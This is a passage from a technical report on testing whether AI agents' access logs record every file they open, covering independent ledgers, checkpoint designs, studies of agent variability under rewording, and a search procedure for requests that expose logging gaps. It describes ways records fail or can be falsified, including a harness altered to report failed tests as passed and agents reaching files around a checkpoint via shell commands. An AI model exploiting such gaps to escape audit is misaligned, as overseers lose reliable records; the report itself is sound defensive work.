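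Completeness needs a different measure. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed permissions and audit trails, defines it as the share of calls observed at the receiving end that have a matching log entry. In the notation used here, this is

|I(x) ∩ L(x)| / |I(x)|.

This is the action coverage rate, with the independent record in place of the true accesses. *Mandato* describes a plan to measure this rate while deliberately restarting the logging software and interrupting the services it depends on. The plan sets a target of 100% and treats any missing entry as a defect.

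An independent record is useless if someone can quietly change it, so Dai and colleagues chained the ledger's rows and had a public service timestamp the latest one. In their early runs, the harness inherited the login details for the ledger's database and could have added rows to it. It never did, but for the runs with GPT-5.5 they gave each writer its own account and blocked every network route except the one through the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

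### What the ledger cannot record

Outside the model traffic, the ledger records programs that start and files that change, but not files that a program only reads. A read therefore appears only if the harness sends the content to the model. This is enough for the definition of access used here, but not for a company that also wants to know which files a script searched without returning any text. AgentSight's record of opened files could fill that gap.

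The output of the last tool in a run causes a related problem. The run ends before the harness sends this output to the model, so the model traffic doesn't include it. The ledger has only the exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. One of the two alterations missed in the 84 runs changed such an output from "failed" to "passed". The comparison also ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because the ledger has no independent source for them.

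A proxy can only record what the harness sends, even if it is false. Dai and colleagues changed mini-swe-agent so that when a test failed, both the model and the record received a report that it had passed. The model traffic therefore matched the false record, but the exit codes revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. This is a good reason to record both sides of the harness. In the document assistant, a similar fault would occur if the harness opened the salary list but labelled the text "budget" in both the prompt and the log. Only the file server's log, or a marker in the salary list, would reveal the mistake.

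The remaining weakness is that the operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This won't always be possible, since the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls for the two harnesses added later.

### Recording at a point that every access must pass

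An independent record can detect a gap, but a better design would prevent wording from affecting the log. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a relevant principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle was written for permissions, but the same checkpoint is a natural place to write the log because no access can happen without passing it.

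In the document assistant, the checkpoint could be a small service that holds the only key to the files. When it receives a request for the contract, it would

1. identify the run and the employee;
2. check that the employee may read the contract;
3. write the access record;
4. return the contract's text, but only if the record was saved.

This service never receives the employee's wording or the finished answer, so what it records cannot depend on whether the answer is a table or a sentence. In the earlier notation, L(x) = g(A(x)), which means the record depends only on the accesses and the conditional relation holds by design. The faulty harness created its log after the answer was written, by copying file names from the references under it, so the form of the answer could affect the log.

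Saltzer and Schroeder drew several consequences that apply equally to logging. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, or the record could name the wrong employee. It must follow the rule during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also sceptical of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An assistant that keeps the contract's text after one employee's request and reuses it for another's raises the same concern, because the second employee's access never reaches the checkpoint.

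It is hard to ensure that an agent has no route around the checkpoint. An agent that can run shell commands may open a file directly instead of using the file-reading tool, and the wording of a request could influence which it chooses. The gap would then return, even though the checkpoint logged everything that reached it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that restricting the programs and resources behind the tools covers routes that checks on tool calls may miss. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and all their tool servers that logs every call with an identifier linking it to the rest of the run. Such a gateway gives complete mediation only if the network blocks every connection that avoids it.

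A checkpoint also doesn't guarantee an accurate log, since an error in its code could cause a common omission. A request's wording can still affect entries that include text chosen by the model. For example, if the log stores search terms and rejects entries above a certain length, a request that leads to a long search query could leave no record. Testers would still need markers and an independent record to check for such faults, but they would have one small piece of code to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommended small, simple protection mechanisms because errors that open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, so people have to find them by inspection.

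The added delay is small for most agents. Nian and colleagues cite measurements from Aegis, a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs, applies the organisation's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, a task with 20 tool calls would take about 0.17 seconds longer. The delay includes the safety checks, so logging alone should take less time. The proxy that Dai and colleagues used, which only copied messages, added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call.

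Storage can be a bigger burden than time. Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept a copy of each version.

Designers may also save time in ways that weaken the guarantee. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a checkpoint inside an operating system's kernel that holds about 30,000 records in memory and moves the oldest to permanent storage when the space is full. The design does not yet write each decision to permanent storage immediately, which would take about 1 millisecond per decision, so a crash could erase recent records. For a log of who opened the salary list, preventing that loss is probably worth an extra millisecond per read.

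## How much do models and agents change when only the wording changes?

Agents behave differently from run to run even when the request is identical, and rewording the request adds to the variation. A tester needs to know how large both effects usually are before attributing a difference between two access logs to faulty logging. Most published measurements cover answers and tool calls, and very few cover the files an agent opened.

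### Repeating an identical request

Suppose the document assistant opens the budget in 80% of runs on a certain request. The probability that it opens the budget in only one of two runs is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If a tester runs two wordings once each, accurate logs will therefore differ in about a third of pairs even if the wording has no effect.

Yagubyan (2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task, in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to check a calendar for conflicts and email the people affected. Four tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation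 came from the models.

One of Yagubyan's measures compares the order of tool calls. If s and s′ are the lists of tools called in two runs, their similarity is

1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|),

where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other, and the vertical bars give the length of a list. For example, one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another run skips the contact. One deletion separates them and the longer list has three calls, so the similarity is 2/3. A second measure compares the arguments, which are the details that the model passes to a tool, such as a name or a date. At each step, it divides the number of details that both runs share by the number that occur in either.

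The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. On the vague tasks, these fell to 0.79 and 0.52. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools, depending on the model.

Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. But it is the most important kind of variation for access records, because a file's name is an argument of the tool that reads it. An assistant that reads the contract today and the salary list tomorrow calls the same tool both times, so it would score 1 on the first measure. Much of the variation was in search terms, date formats and the text of messages, and none of the ten tools opened a file, so the figure of 0.69 is not an estimate of how often agents switch files.

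Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, counted the files that a coding agent read. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 programming tasks. Each task had a tidy and an untidy version of the same software, and the agent attempted each version ten times with the same instructions. Across those ten runs, the model typically took in about 2.5 times as much text in the most expensive run as in the cheapest, and the number of files it read varied even more. Tidying the software barely changed the share of tests that the agent's work passed, but the agent returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. An agent's file accesses can therefore change considerably while its test results stay about the same.

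Yagubyan used a temperature of 1, a common default for the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that limits on numerical precision can still change the model's choice, and a tool may return something slightly different. Every later step then builds on the altered history. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web-development agents, includes two sets of runs at temperature zero whose first attempts should have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks passed in one set and failed in the other. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) gives similar rates for established coding agents. When the same agent repeated a task, one run succeeded and the other failed in 13% of pairs for Claude Code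 and 14% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Paraphrases and changes of layout

Rewording can mean anything from an extra space to an entirely new sentence. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared paraphrases and synonyms, which replace the words that carry a question's meaning, with changes in presentation, which reorder the sentences, lay them out as a list or add an irrelevant sentence.

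The ten models ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They answered school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics and questions that combine facts from several documents. Each model worked in two ways, by reasoning in text alone and by alternating between reasoning and actions. This made 60 configurations, and eight more, which varied the model that wrote the paraphrases, brought the total to 68. Together they covered 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 reworded ones.

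The inconsistency rate is the share of reworded questions whose final answer differs from the answer to the original. Zhang and Guo compared the rate for paraphrases and synonyms with the rate for changes of presentation, after matching the two groups by the size of the edits. The rate was 19.69 percentage points higher for paraphrases and synonyms, and it was higher for them in 64 of the 68 configurations.

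Zhang and Guo compared each reworded question with a single run of the original and did not rerun the original unchanged, so their rates include changes that happen by chance. If an agent changes 15% of its answers on identical reruns, each rate includes roughly 15 percentage points of chance variation. Subtracting one rate from the other removes most of it, so chance alone would not explain why one group ranks above the other. But the study can't show whether laying a question out as a list changes an agent's answers more often than asking the original question again.

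The size of the gap is also doubtful. Without the Qwen models, it falls to 11.10 points. Zhang and Guo held out an eleventh model, Qwen2.5 14B, as a check, and its gap was only 1.08 points even in the configurations where they expected to find one. A very small model wrote most of the paraphrases and may sometimes have changed the question, whereas fixed rules produced the changes of presentation. When a second model repeated 1,486 of the study's automated judgements, its agreement with the first was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Using the second model's judgements, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 configurations.

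Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations, built 36 of them into a testing tool called LLMorph, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of tests, with rates for single relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The study does have a baseline, a relation that leaves the text unchanged and requires the same answer. The models violated it in 10% of its tests.

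| Change to the text | Tests that failed | Difference from unchanged text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | |
| capital letters | 10% | 0 points |
| extra spaces | 12% | 2 points |
| paraphrase | 17% | 7 points |
| synonyms | 19% | 9 points |

The tests on unchanged text cover a somewhat different mix of tasks, so the last column is approximate. Still, more than half of the failures under paraphrasing might have occurred without paraphrasing. Changing capital letters and spaces had little effect beyond chance, which supports the ranking in *AgentDiff*.

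A change of layout may still cause errors when its average effect is small. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to answer a question about glaciers from a short text that did not contain the answer. It correctly replied "unknown", but after the tool added random spaces, it replied "cirque". A single pair of answers can also differ by chance, though.

The experiment by de Zarzà and colleagues also included an unchanged repeat of each science problem, but each model answered each version only once. The experiment scored each answer by how closely its embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, matched that of a reference solution. A response counted as stable if rewording changed its score by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, was stable in 79.6% of cases, and the least stable, gpt-oss-20b, in 27.0%. These percentages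 correspond to 152 comparisons per model (19 problems in eight versions each), so they count the unchanged repeats together with the rewordings instead of using the repeats as a baseline.

An embedding score is a poor guide to whether an agent did the same thing. Two solutions that differ only in the final number can have nearly the same embedding even though one is wrong. Similarly, "I read the contract" and "I read the budget" are similar sentences that describe opening different files. The models had no tools in this experiment, so it did not test whether rewording changes which files an agent opens or whether a harness records those accesses.

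### Where two runs begin to differ

Zhang and Guo also looked at the steps before the final answer in 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5 14B. The first action usually stayed the same under both kinds of change. From the second step on, the model's written reasoning resembled the original less after a paraphrase than after a change of presentation. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the difference was 0.056 at the second step and about 0.09 at the third and fourth. They call this "stealth divergence" because someone who watched only the first action would think nothing had changed.

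This gives testers of access logs a reason to compare whole runs, not just the first file opened. The evidence is limited because the drift was in the reasoning text, and a model can reason in different words and still open the same files. The original ten models also gave mixed results. On arithmetic, paraphrases led to longer departures from the original run than changes of presentation did. On the questions about several documents, which are closest to an office assistant's work, changes of presentation led to longer departures, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

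In Yagubyan's study, 60% of the first differences between tool sequences occurred in the first two steps, which seems to contradict Zhang and Guo's results. But even the hard tasks in Yagubyan's study took only about three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge. An agent that reads dozens of files has many more later steps.

### Rewordings that change the question

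A tester can also cause a false alarm by writing a follow-up request with a different meaning. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms in the sample of violations that Cho and colleagues examined by hand. In one case, a tool that imitates spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Synonyms can also cause false alarms. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise its score for positive sentiment, although it would make no difference in many other tasks. The share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

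Repeating a test does not expose this error. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed every time. In the sample examined by hand, 21% of real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms from faulty transformations and at most 11% of false alarms from faulty comparisons of the answers. Repetition therefore filters out many chance failures, but a failure caused by an altered question can recur even more consistently than a real fault. If asking for a table makes the document assistant need a second file, the assistant will open that file on every rerun.

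So the tester has to check the requests themselves. In *AgentDiff*, a model accepted a paraphrase if correct solutions to both versions would give the same answer. Changes in presentation had to preserve all numbers, units and question words. Checking for the same answer is sensible for mathematics but too weak for access records, because two requests can have the same correct answer and still require different files. "What do we owe the supplier in March?" and "What does the contract say we owe the supplier in March?" may both have the answer £4,000, but the budget is enough to answer the first, while the second requires the contract.

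Rewordings that change the verb need particular care, because the verb can affect whether an agent calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" with verbs that ask for analysis. In a set-up that kept the agent's instructions and output format but omitted its tool descriptions, Qwen3-8B began its reply with a tool call with probability 0.95 after a neutral verb and 0.41 after an analysis verb. When the instructions were also removed, leaving only the output format, both probabilities were close to 1. An employee might use "go through the contract" and "analyse the contract" interchangeably, but an agent may treat only one of them as an instruction to open the file.

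A practical check has four steps:

1. Keep names, numbers, dates, verbs and any hint about where to look the same in both requests, unless one of them is the thing under test.
2. Ask two people who have not seen any logs to list the files that each request requires.
3. Discard the pair if the lists differ, and do this before running the test, because discarding pairs with surprising logs would also remove the faults.
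4. Inspect the text that actually reached the model, since the harness may have added or removed something.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) automates the last step for experiments with coding agents. Its software reconstructed 75,606 requests to the model and confirmed that, in all 4,620 runs analysed, the prompts differed from the standard version only in the intended way. Whether the change preserved the meaning is still a matter of judgement.

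### Models released in 2026

The models in the LLMorph study are old, including a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They worked as agents on 165 general tasks, some involving files, and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times in its original wording and also received five paraphrases of it.

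Models still differed substantially in their sensitivity to paraphrasing, though the newest had improved modestly. Most models coped almost perfectly when the experimenters changed the names and data formats that the tools used. On identical reruns, agents chose much the same types of action but varied the order, and they often failed at tasks they had solved before. The study measures consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a task that an agent solves four times out of five scores only 0.36.

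The study measures robustness to paraphrasing as the success rate on paraphrased tasks divided by the success rate on the originals. This ratio can miss changes in behaviour. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, although ten results have changed. The agent may also have read different files in two successful runs, which the ratio doesn't measure.

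Some later models are more consistent when they repeat the same task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's Astra received the same score on all five attempts at 48 of 50 tasks. In *EvoWeb* (2026), Claude Fable 5's overall web development grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 between repeated evaluations, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

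*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 should have rejected 30 flawed problems. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, but only 12 in a new run from a second round of tests, which began about a day after the first. If a tester ran every request for a sentence on Monday and every request for a table on Tuesday, a shift of that size would look like an effect of the wording. Alternating the two requests throughout the test prevents this mistake.

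Wording also still affects late-2026 models. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe an alien creature and scored how novel the descriptions were. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt, between 3.80 and 4.50 with four rewordings, and 6.57 with a fifth. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 3.20 to 5.40 with the fifth rewording. Each rewording had only ten responses, so chance may have contributed. The fifth rewording asked for an organism on "a planet other than Earth", which may have changed the request slightly by inviting a contrast with life on Earth. The task was creative writing without tools, so the results don't show how often a current agent would open different files.

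### Are changes of format cleaner tests of a log?

The results of *AgentDiff* and LLMorph suggest that a tester should begin with changes of format. If these disturb the agent less than paraphrases do, a difference between two logs has fewer possible explanations other than a logging fault. But both studies changed the format of the question, for example with spaces, capital letters or bullet points, whereas Copilot's fault depended on the form of answer the user requested. Requesting a different form of answer changes what the agent has to produce, and there is much less evidence that its behaviour otherwise stays the same.

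*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) contains strong evidence that wording can change whether a model calls a tool. The experiments gave models problems about graphs and molecules in several wordings, with clauses about the format of the output. With Qwen2.5 72B, the share of graph problems on which the model called a tool differed by 0.99 between wordings, so one wording led to a tool call almost every time and another almost never. The difference disappeared when every wording ended in the same sentence instead. The effect depended on the model, and the same change widened the difference for Qwen3 8B from 0.10 to 0.21. If the document assistant behaved like Qwen2.5 72B, it might open the contract when asked for a sentence but answer without opening anything when asked for a table, and an empty log would then be correct.

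Studies of agents that work with files support the idea only in part. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that format had little effect, but it changed the format of the tools' data and measured success, not accesses. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small coding model called E4B solved about the same share of tasks when details of its prompts changed. But one of these changes, which removed the model's earlier reasoning from each request, raised the average time per run from 78 to 137 seconds, so the agent was working differently.

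None of these studies measured whether changing the format has less effect than paraphrasing on which files an agent opens. That it does is a reasonable working assumption for changes to the layout of a request. For changes to the form of the answer, it is close to a guess, and a tester should rely on it only with an independent record or markers to show what the agent opened. The test should still include requests for different forms of answer, because they can expose faults like Copilot's.

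The tester also has to divide a limited number of runs between wordings and repeats. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) faces the same problem with altered versions of programs. It compares 20 runs on the original with one run on each of 20 versions. The original's runs vary only because the agent does, while the others vary because of both the agent and the change. If the tester makes R runs in total, with K runs on each version, the variance of the estimated average is

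(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² is the variance between versions and ν is the average variance between runs on the same version.

Suppose the assistant's log omits the contract in 60% of runs for half of all possible wordings and never omits it for the other half. The average omission rate is 30%, σ² is 0.09 and ν is 0.12. A set of 100 runs estimates that average more precisely if each run uses a different wording. The standard error is then about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for ten runs on each of ten wordings.

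Running many wordings once each is a poor way to confirm a fault that affects only one of them. If one wording in 100 causes omissions 60% of the time and the others cause none, the average rate is 0.6%, and a single run of each wording has a 40% chance of producing no omissions. A tester who already suspects a particular wording, such as a request for a table, should run it many times, alternating with repeats of the original request.

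## How could a program search for the requests that expose gaps?

Zack Korman found the gap in Copilot's log by accident. A program could search for such gaps by trying thousands of requests, far more than a tester could reword by hand. It would generate requests, run the agent on each one, compare the log with an independent record and use the results to choose the next ones. Researchers have automated most of these steps for other kinds of software, but no published study appears to combine them to test agents' access records.

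This kind of search best suits an agent's maker, or a company that runs the agent itself, because it needs a separate test deployment with invented files. On a live system, every gap it found would leave a real access out of the log.

### A search with 6,000 runs

The simplest plan is a grid. The tester writes 50 ordinary tasks for the document assistant and applies 12 transformations from the catalogue of relations to each task. One of the 12 should leave the task unchanged, as a baseline. Running every resulting request 10 times takes 50 × 12 × 10 = 6,000 runs. If each run lasts a minute, the grid takes 100 hours, or 10 hours on ten copies of the test deployment.

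Ten repeats of a request are more than it takes to find a frequent fault, but they can easily miss a rare one. Suppose the assistant opens the contract in every run. If a request causes an omission 60% of the time, two runs have an 84% chance of showing at least one. If the omission rate is 5%, even ten runs have only a 40% chance. A search can therefore test each request twice at first and use the remaining runs on requests where something looks wrong. The following pseudocode divides the 6,000 runs this way.

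```
TEST(request):
    restore the test files, the search index and the agent's memory
    put a new marker in each test file
    run the agent on the request in a new conversation
    I = accesses in the independent record
    L = accesses in the log
    return omissions (I \ L), fabrications (L \ I), partial signals

SEARCH(50 seed tasks, 12 transformations):

    first pass (50 × 12 × 2 = 1,200 runs)
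        for each task and transformation, in random order:
            build the request
            discard it if it no longer asks for the same work
            TEST it twice and store the results

    guided search (3,600 runs)
        repeat until the runs are used up:
            choose a stored request, favouring high scores
            apply another transformation to it
            discard it if it no longer asks for the same work
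            TEST it, store the results and calculate its score

    reduction and confirmation (1,200 runs)
        for each of the five strongest findings:
            find the smallest wording difference that keeps the gap
            TEST both wordings 20 more times each
        group the findings by cause
```

The reset may take longer than the run because the search index has to add the new markers, so preparing several copies of the deployment in advance can be quicker.

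*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) describes 193 file-management tasks, with 32 folder structures and scripts that set them up. These could serve as seed tasks for an agent that works with local files. In *Differential Debugger Testing* (2018), Lehmann and Pradel replaced random numbers and the current date with fixed values to remove sources of variation from the programs they used. A tester can fix the date that an agent sees in the same way, but still needs the repeat runs.

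### Scoring requests when almost every log looks right

A guided search needs a score for each request, and the omission rate is a poor score on its own because omissions are rare and a log entry is either present or missing. If one request in 1,000 exposes a fault, the other 999 all score zero, including those that differ from it by a single word, so the scores don't show where to look next.

Partial signals can supply that hint. An entry might lack a field, such as the file's sensitivity label. It might appear later than usual, or a different part of the harness's code might write it. Suppose the document assistant's harness has separate code for long answers that writes the access record only when the answer is complete. If the connection closes before then, the record is lost. Few requests cause an omission, but every long answer causes a late entry. A search that rewards lateness would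 soon concentrate on long answers, where the omissions occur. A late entry may be harmless, so the tester should use it only to choose requests and not report it as a gap.

Three kinds of search depend on the score to different degrees.

| Kind of search | How it chooses the next request | What happens when nearly all scores are zero |
|---|---|---|
| random | picks tasks and transformations by chance | no effect, since it ignores scores |
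| evolutionary | alters and combines the requests with the highest scores | it works little better than random search |
| model-guided | a language model proposes requests after reading documentation, code or earlier results | the model can still make informed guesses, but may repeat itself |

Random search is a stronger alternative to guided search than it might seem. If one request in 1,000 exposes a fault in 60% of runs, 3,600 runs on randomly chosen requests have an 88% chance of producing at least one omission. If only one request in 10,000 does so, the chance falls to 19%, and guiding the search becomes much more valuable.

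The debugger tests by Lehmann and Pradel are close to random search, although they called their method feedback-directed. *A Novel Interactive-Guided Differential Testing Approach for FPGA Simulation Debugger Tools* (2025), a study of debuggers for programmable chips, describes the actions in their tests as randomly generated. Their program gave the debuggers in Firefox and Chromium the same series of actions, such as setting a breakpoint or stepping into a function, and compared where each paused and which variables it showed. By default, it set one breakpoint for every ten lines, removed a new breakpoint with probability 0.2 and performed at most 20 further actions. In one trace, the program asked for a breakpoint on line 275. Firefox put it there, but Chromium put it on line 279. Each action gave the program something to compare, whereas an agent may work for several minutes and produce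 one access record.

Milev and colleagues provide some evidence about model-guided search. They looked for requests that made an agent's tools fail with an error. In their two simpler methods, GPT-4o wrote requests that might cause a failure after reading a tool's name and documentation and, in one method, its source code. They compared these methods with ToolFuzz, which combines a language model with a library of invented names and values.

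| Method | Requests tried | Requests that caused an error | Different errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| model with documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| model with documentation and source code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

All three methods found about the same number of different errors, but the model on its own needed six to nine times as many requests because so many repeated earlier ones. Newer models would probably write more varied requests. The comparison still suggests that a search should reward a request for being different from earlier ones as well as for causing an error, and that the number of failing requests is a bad measure of success.

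### Using the harness's code as a guide

Makers who can see which parts of the harness run have a further signal. Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025) propose Metamorphic Coverage, which measures the code that one request of a pair runs and the other does not. If Cov(x) is the set of lines that run on input x, then

MC(x, x′) = (Cov(x) ∪ Cov(x′)) \ (Cov(x) ∩ Cov(x′)).

One example is a program that should give the difference between two numbers, regardless of which is larger. It has separate code for each case, and the code for a larger second number wrongly adds one. For the inputs 2 and 3, it gives 2 instead of 1. Swapping the inputs runs the correct code, which gives 1, so the mismatch reveals the fault. Adding one to both inputs runs the faulty code again and gives 2 again, so this relation misses the fault. With suitable inputs, testing either relation eventually runs every line of the program,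 so ordinary code coverage is the same for both. Metamorphic Coverage, however, is empty for the relation that misses the fault.

To test this on real software, Ba and colleagues examined 64 bugs that metamorphic tests had found in databases, a compiler and programs that solve logical formulas. For 50 of them, the developers' fix changed at least one line that ran for only one of the two paired inputs. Ba and colleagues then used the measure to guide a search for bugs in two databases, SQLite and DuckDB. In runs of up to 24 hours, this search found 6.2 bugs on average, compared with 4.4 for a search guided by ordinary code coverage, and it did better in 10 of the 11 combinations of database and relation. A third method, based on how databases plan their queries, found 6.5 on average.

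This is good evidence that comparing two paths through a program can guide a metamorphic search. The third method's result suggests that signals specific to logging, such as late entries, may be at least as useful. In the long-answer example, Metamorphic Coverage would be high for a short and a long request even if both logs were complete, because only the long request runs the special code.

The measure can be zero for a real bug, for instance when both inputs run the same line but one number is too large for the program to store. It can also be high for a useless pair. If the assistant refuses one of two requests, most of the code for reading files will run only for the other, but comparing them tests almost nothing. The measure can also vary by chance, since an agent may take a different path when it repeats an identical request. A tester could allow for this by comparing how often each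 line of the logging code runs under each wording. Ba and colleagues did not test this.

### Writing the requests and relations automatically

ToolFuzz's second mode more closely resembles metamorphic testing. It builds groups of requests that should mean the same thing, runs the agent on each, and checks whether the agent passes the same details to the tool and whether the tool returns the same output. For example, a question about libraries in San Francisco might be reworded to say "public libraries" or "SF". A third check compares the agent's answers with the most common answer from a language model. ToolFuzz reports a group only if it fails all three checks.

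Milev and colleagues read all the flagged requests to see whether the agent's answer was wrong. ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. The agent had answered 622 of these wrongly, so the other 534 flags, or 46%, were false alarms. The two simpler methods found only 11 and 15 wrong answers among 7,308 and 9,701 requests, and more than 90% of their flags were false. ToolFuzz is therefore much better at generating useful requests, but its checks would be unsuitable for access records because an assistant may pass different search terms to a tool and still have a perfect log. A search for gaps should keep the groups of similar requests and replace the three checks with the comparison between the log and the independent record.

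Programs can also generate the relations. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that evolves them for small Java functions. The tool first runs a function and faulty copies of it on many related pairs of inputs and stores the results. It then creates random candidate relations and repeatedly combines and alters the best of them. In one population of 1,000 candidates, it favours relations with few false alarms, and in another, relations that miss few faults. Every ten rounds, the two populations exchange their best members.

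For a function that calculates kᵉ, GenMorph found that

pow(k, e − 1) = pow(k, e) / k.

A worse candidate is that lowering the exponent always changes the result. This is true for most inputs, but not when k is 1. GenMorph tries each surviving relation on new inputs to remove such mistakes, and for 13 of the 23 functions it removed more than half of them. Ayerdi and colleagues ran 12 searches of 30 minutes each per function. They counted GenMorph as successful for a function if the relations detected over 20% of artificial faults on average, and it succeeded for 18 functions. For 10 functions the relations detected more than half of the faults.

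Storing the results would be even more useful for agents, because a tester could check thousands of candidate relations against 6,000 stored runs without running the agent again. But GenMorph excludes functions that read files or behave randomly, and agents do both. It also treats the program's present behaviour as correct. If the document assistant's log always omitted the salary list, GenMorph would produce relations that hold despite the omission. The stored examples of correct behaviour should therefore come only from runs in which the log matched the independent record.

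GenMorph compares candidates first on one measure, such as false alarms, and uses the others only to break ties. A search for gaps could rank requests the same way, comparing omission rates first, then missing fields, then delays. Adding the measures into a single score would be riskier, because a request with many slightly late entries could outrank one that caused an entry to be omitted.

Language models can write relations for software that is too complicated for GenMorph. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, gave three models the code and documentation of ten open-source libraries. The models wrote 3,475 relations, and two of the researchers judged 77% of them applicable. The models then built relations into 12,351 test programs, with the following results:

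- 1,744 did not compile, even after up to five attempts;
- 4,379 compiled but failed a short trial, nearly all because they reported faults too often;
- 6,228, about half, remained.

In three-hour tests, these programs produced 1,528 different crashes, 1,466 of them violations of a check written into the test. The original test programs had produced two. Qian and colleagues warn that some of the new crashes may be false alarms, so the total shows that the models can produce many candidate faults but doesn't measure how many faults exist.

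Their trial discarded any program that crashed in more than 0.01% of its executions. This threshold is sensible for mature libraries, but for access logs it would discard a relation that correctly detected an omission in 60% of runs. A better trial would apply each new relation to stored runs whose logs match the independent record. A violation there means the relation is wrong or the wording changed what the agent accessed.

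A model could also derive relations from a description of what the log should contain, such as Microsoft's documentation of the AccessedResources field. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several model agents. One extracts requirements from a specification, another writes relations, and another checks and corrects them. Ordinary software then runs the tests, so a model's mistake can't affect how they run. For a simulated engine cooler, one relation was that more load on the engine should eventually make the oil hotter. The researchers tried the system only on this simulation, which is too little to show how well it would read a log's documentation.

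### Finding the smallest difference in wording

A request found by the guided search may differ from the original in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the gap. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), automatically removes the irrelevant differences. In one of their examples, it reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line.

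For two wordings, the method works on the list of edits that turn one into the other:

1. Divide the edits into two groups and apply each group separately to the original request.
2. If the gap appears with one group alone, discard the other group and repeat step 1.
3. If it appears with neither, divide the edits into smaller groups. Try each group alone, and also all the edits except that group.
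4. Stop when removing any single remaining edit makes the gap disappear.

Suppose a follow-up request contains eight edits, including a greeting, a different order of items and a table instead of a sentence. If the table alone causes the omission, the method reduces eight edits to four, then two, then one, in at most six tests. It needs more tests if several edits cause the omission only in combination. In the worst case, the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of edits.

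The original method assumes that a test gives the same result each time, but an agent's results can vary between runs. If the table causes an omission in 60% of runs, a single run will miss it 40% of the time, and the method will continue with edits that have nothing to do with the gap. Each test therefore needs several runs and a rule for judging them.

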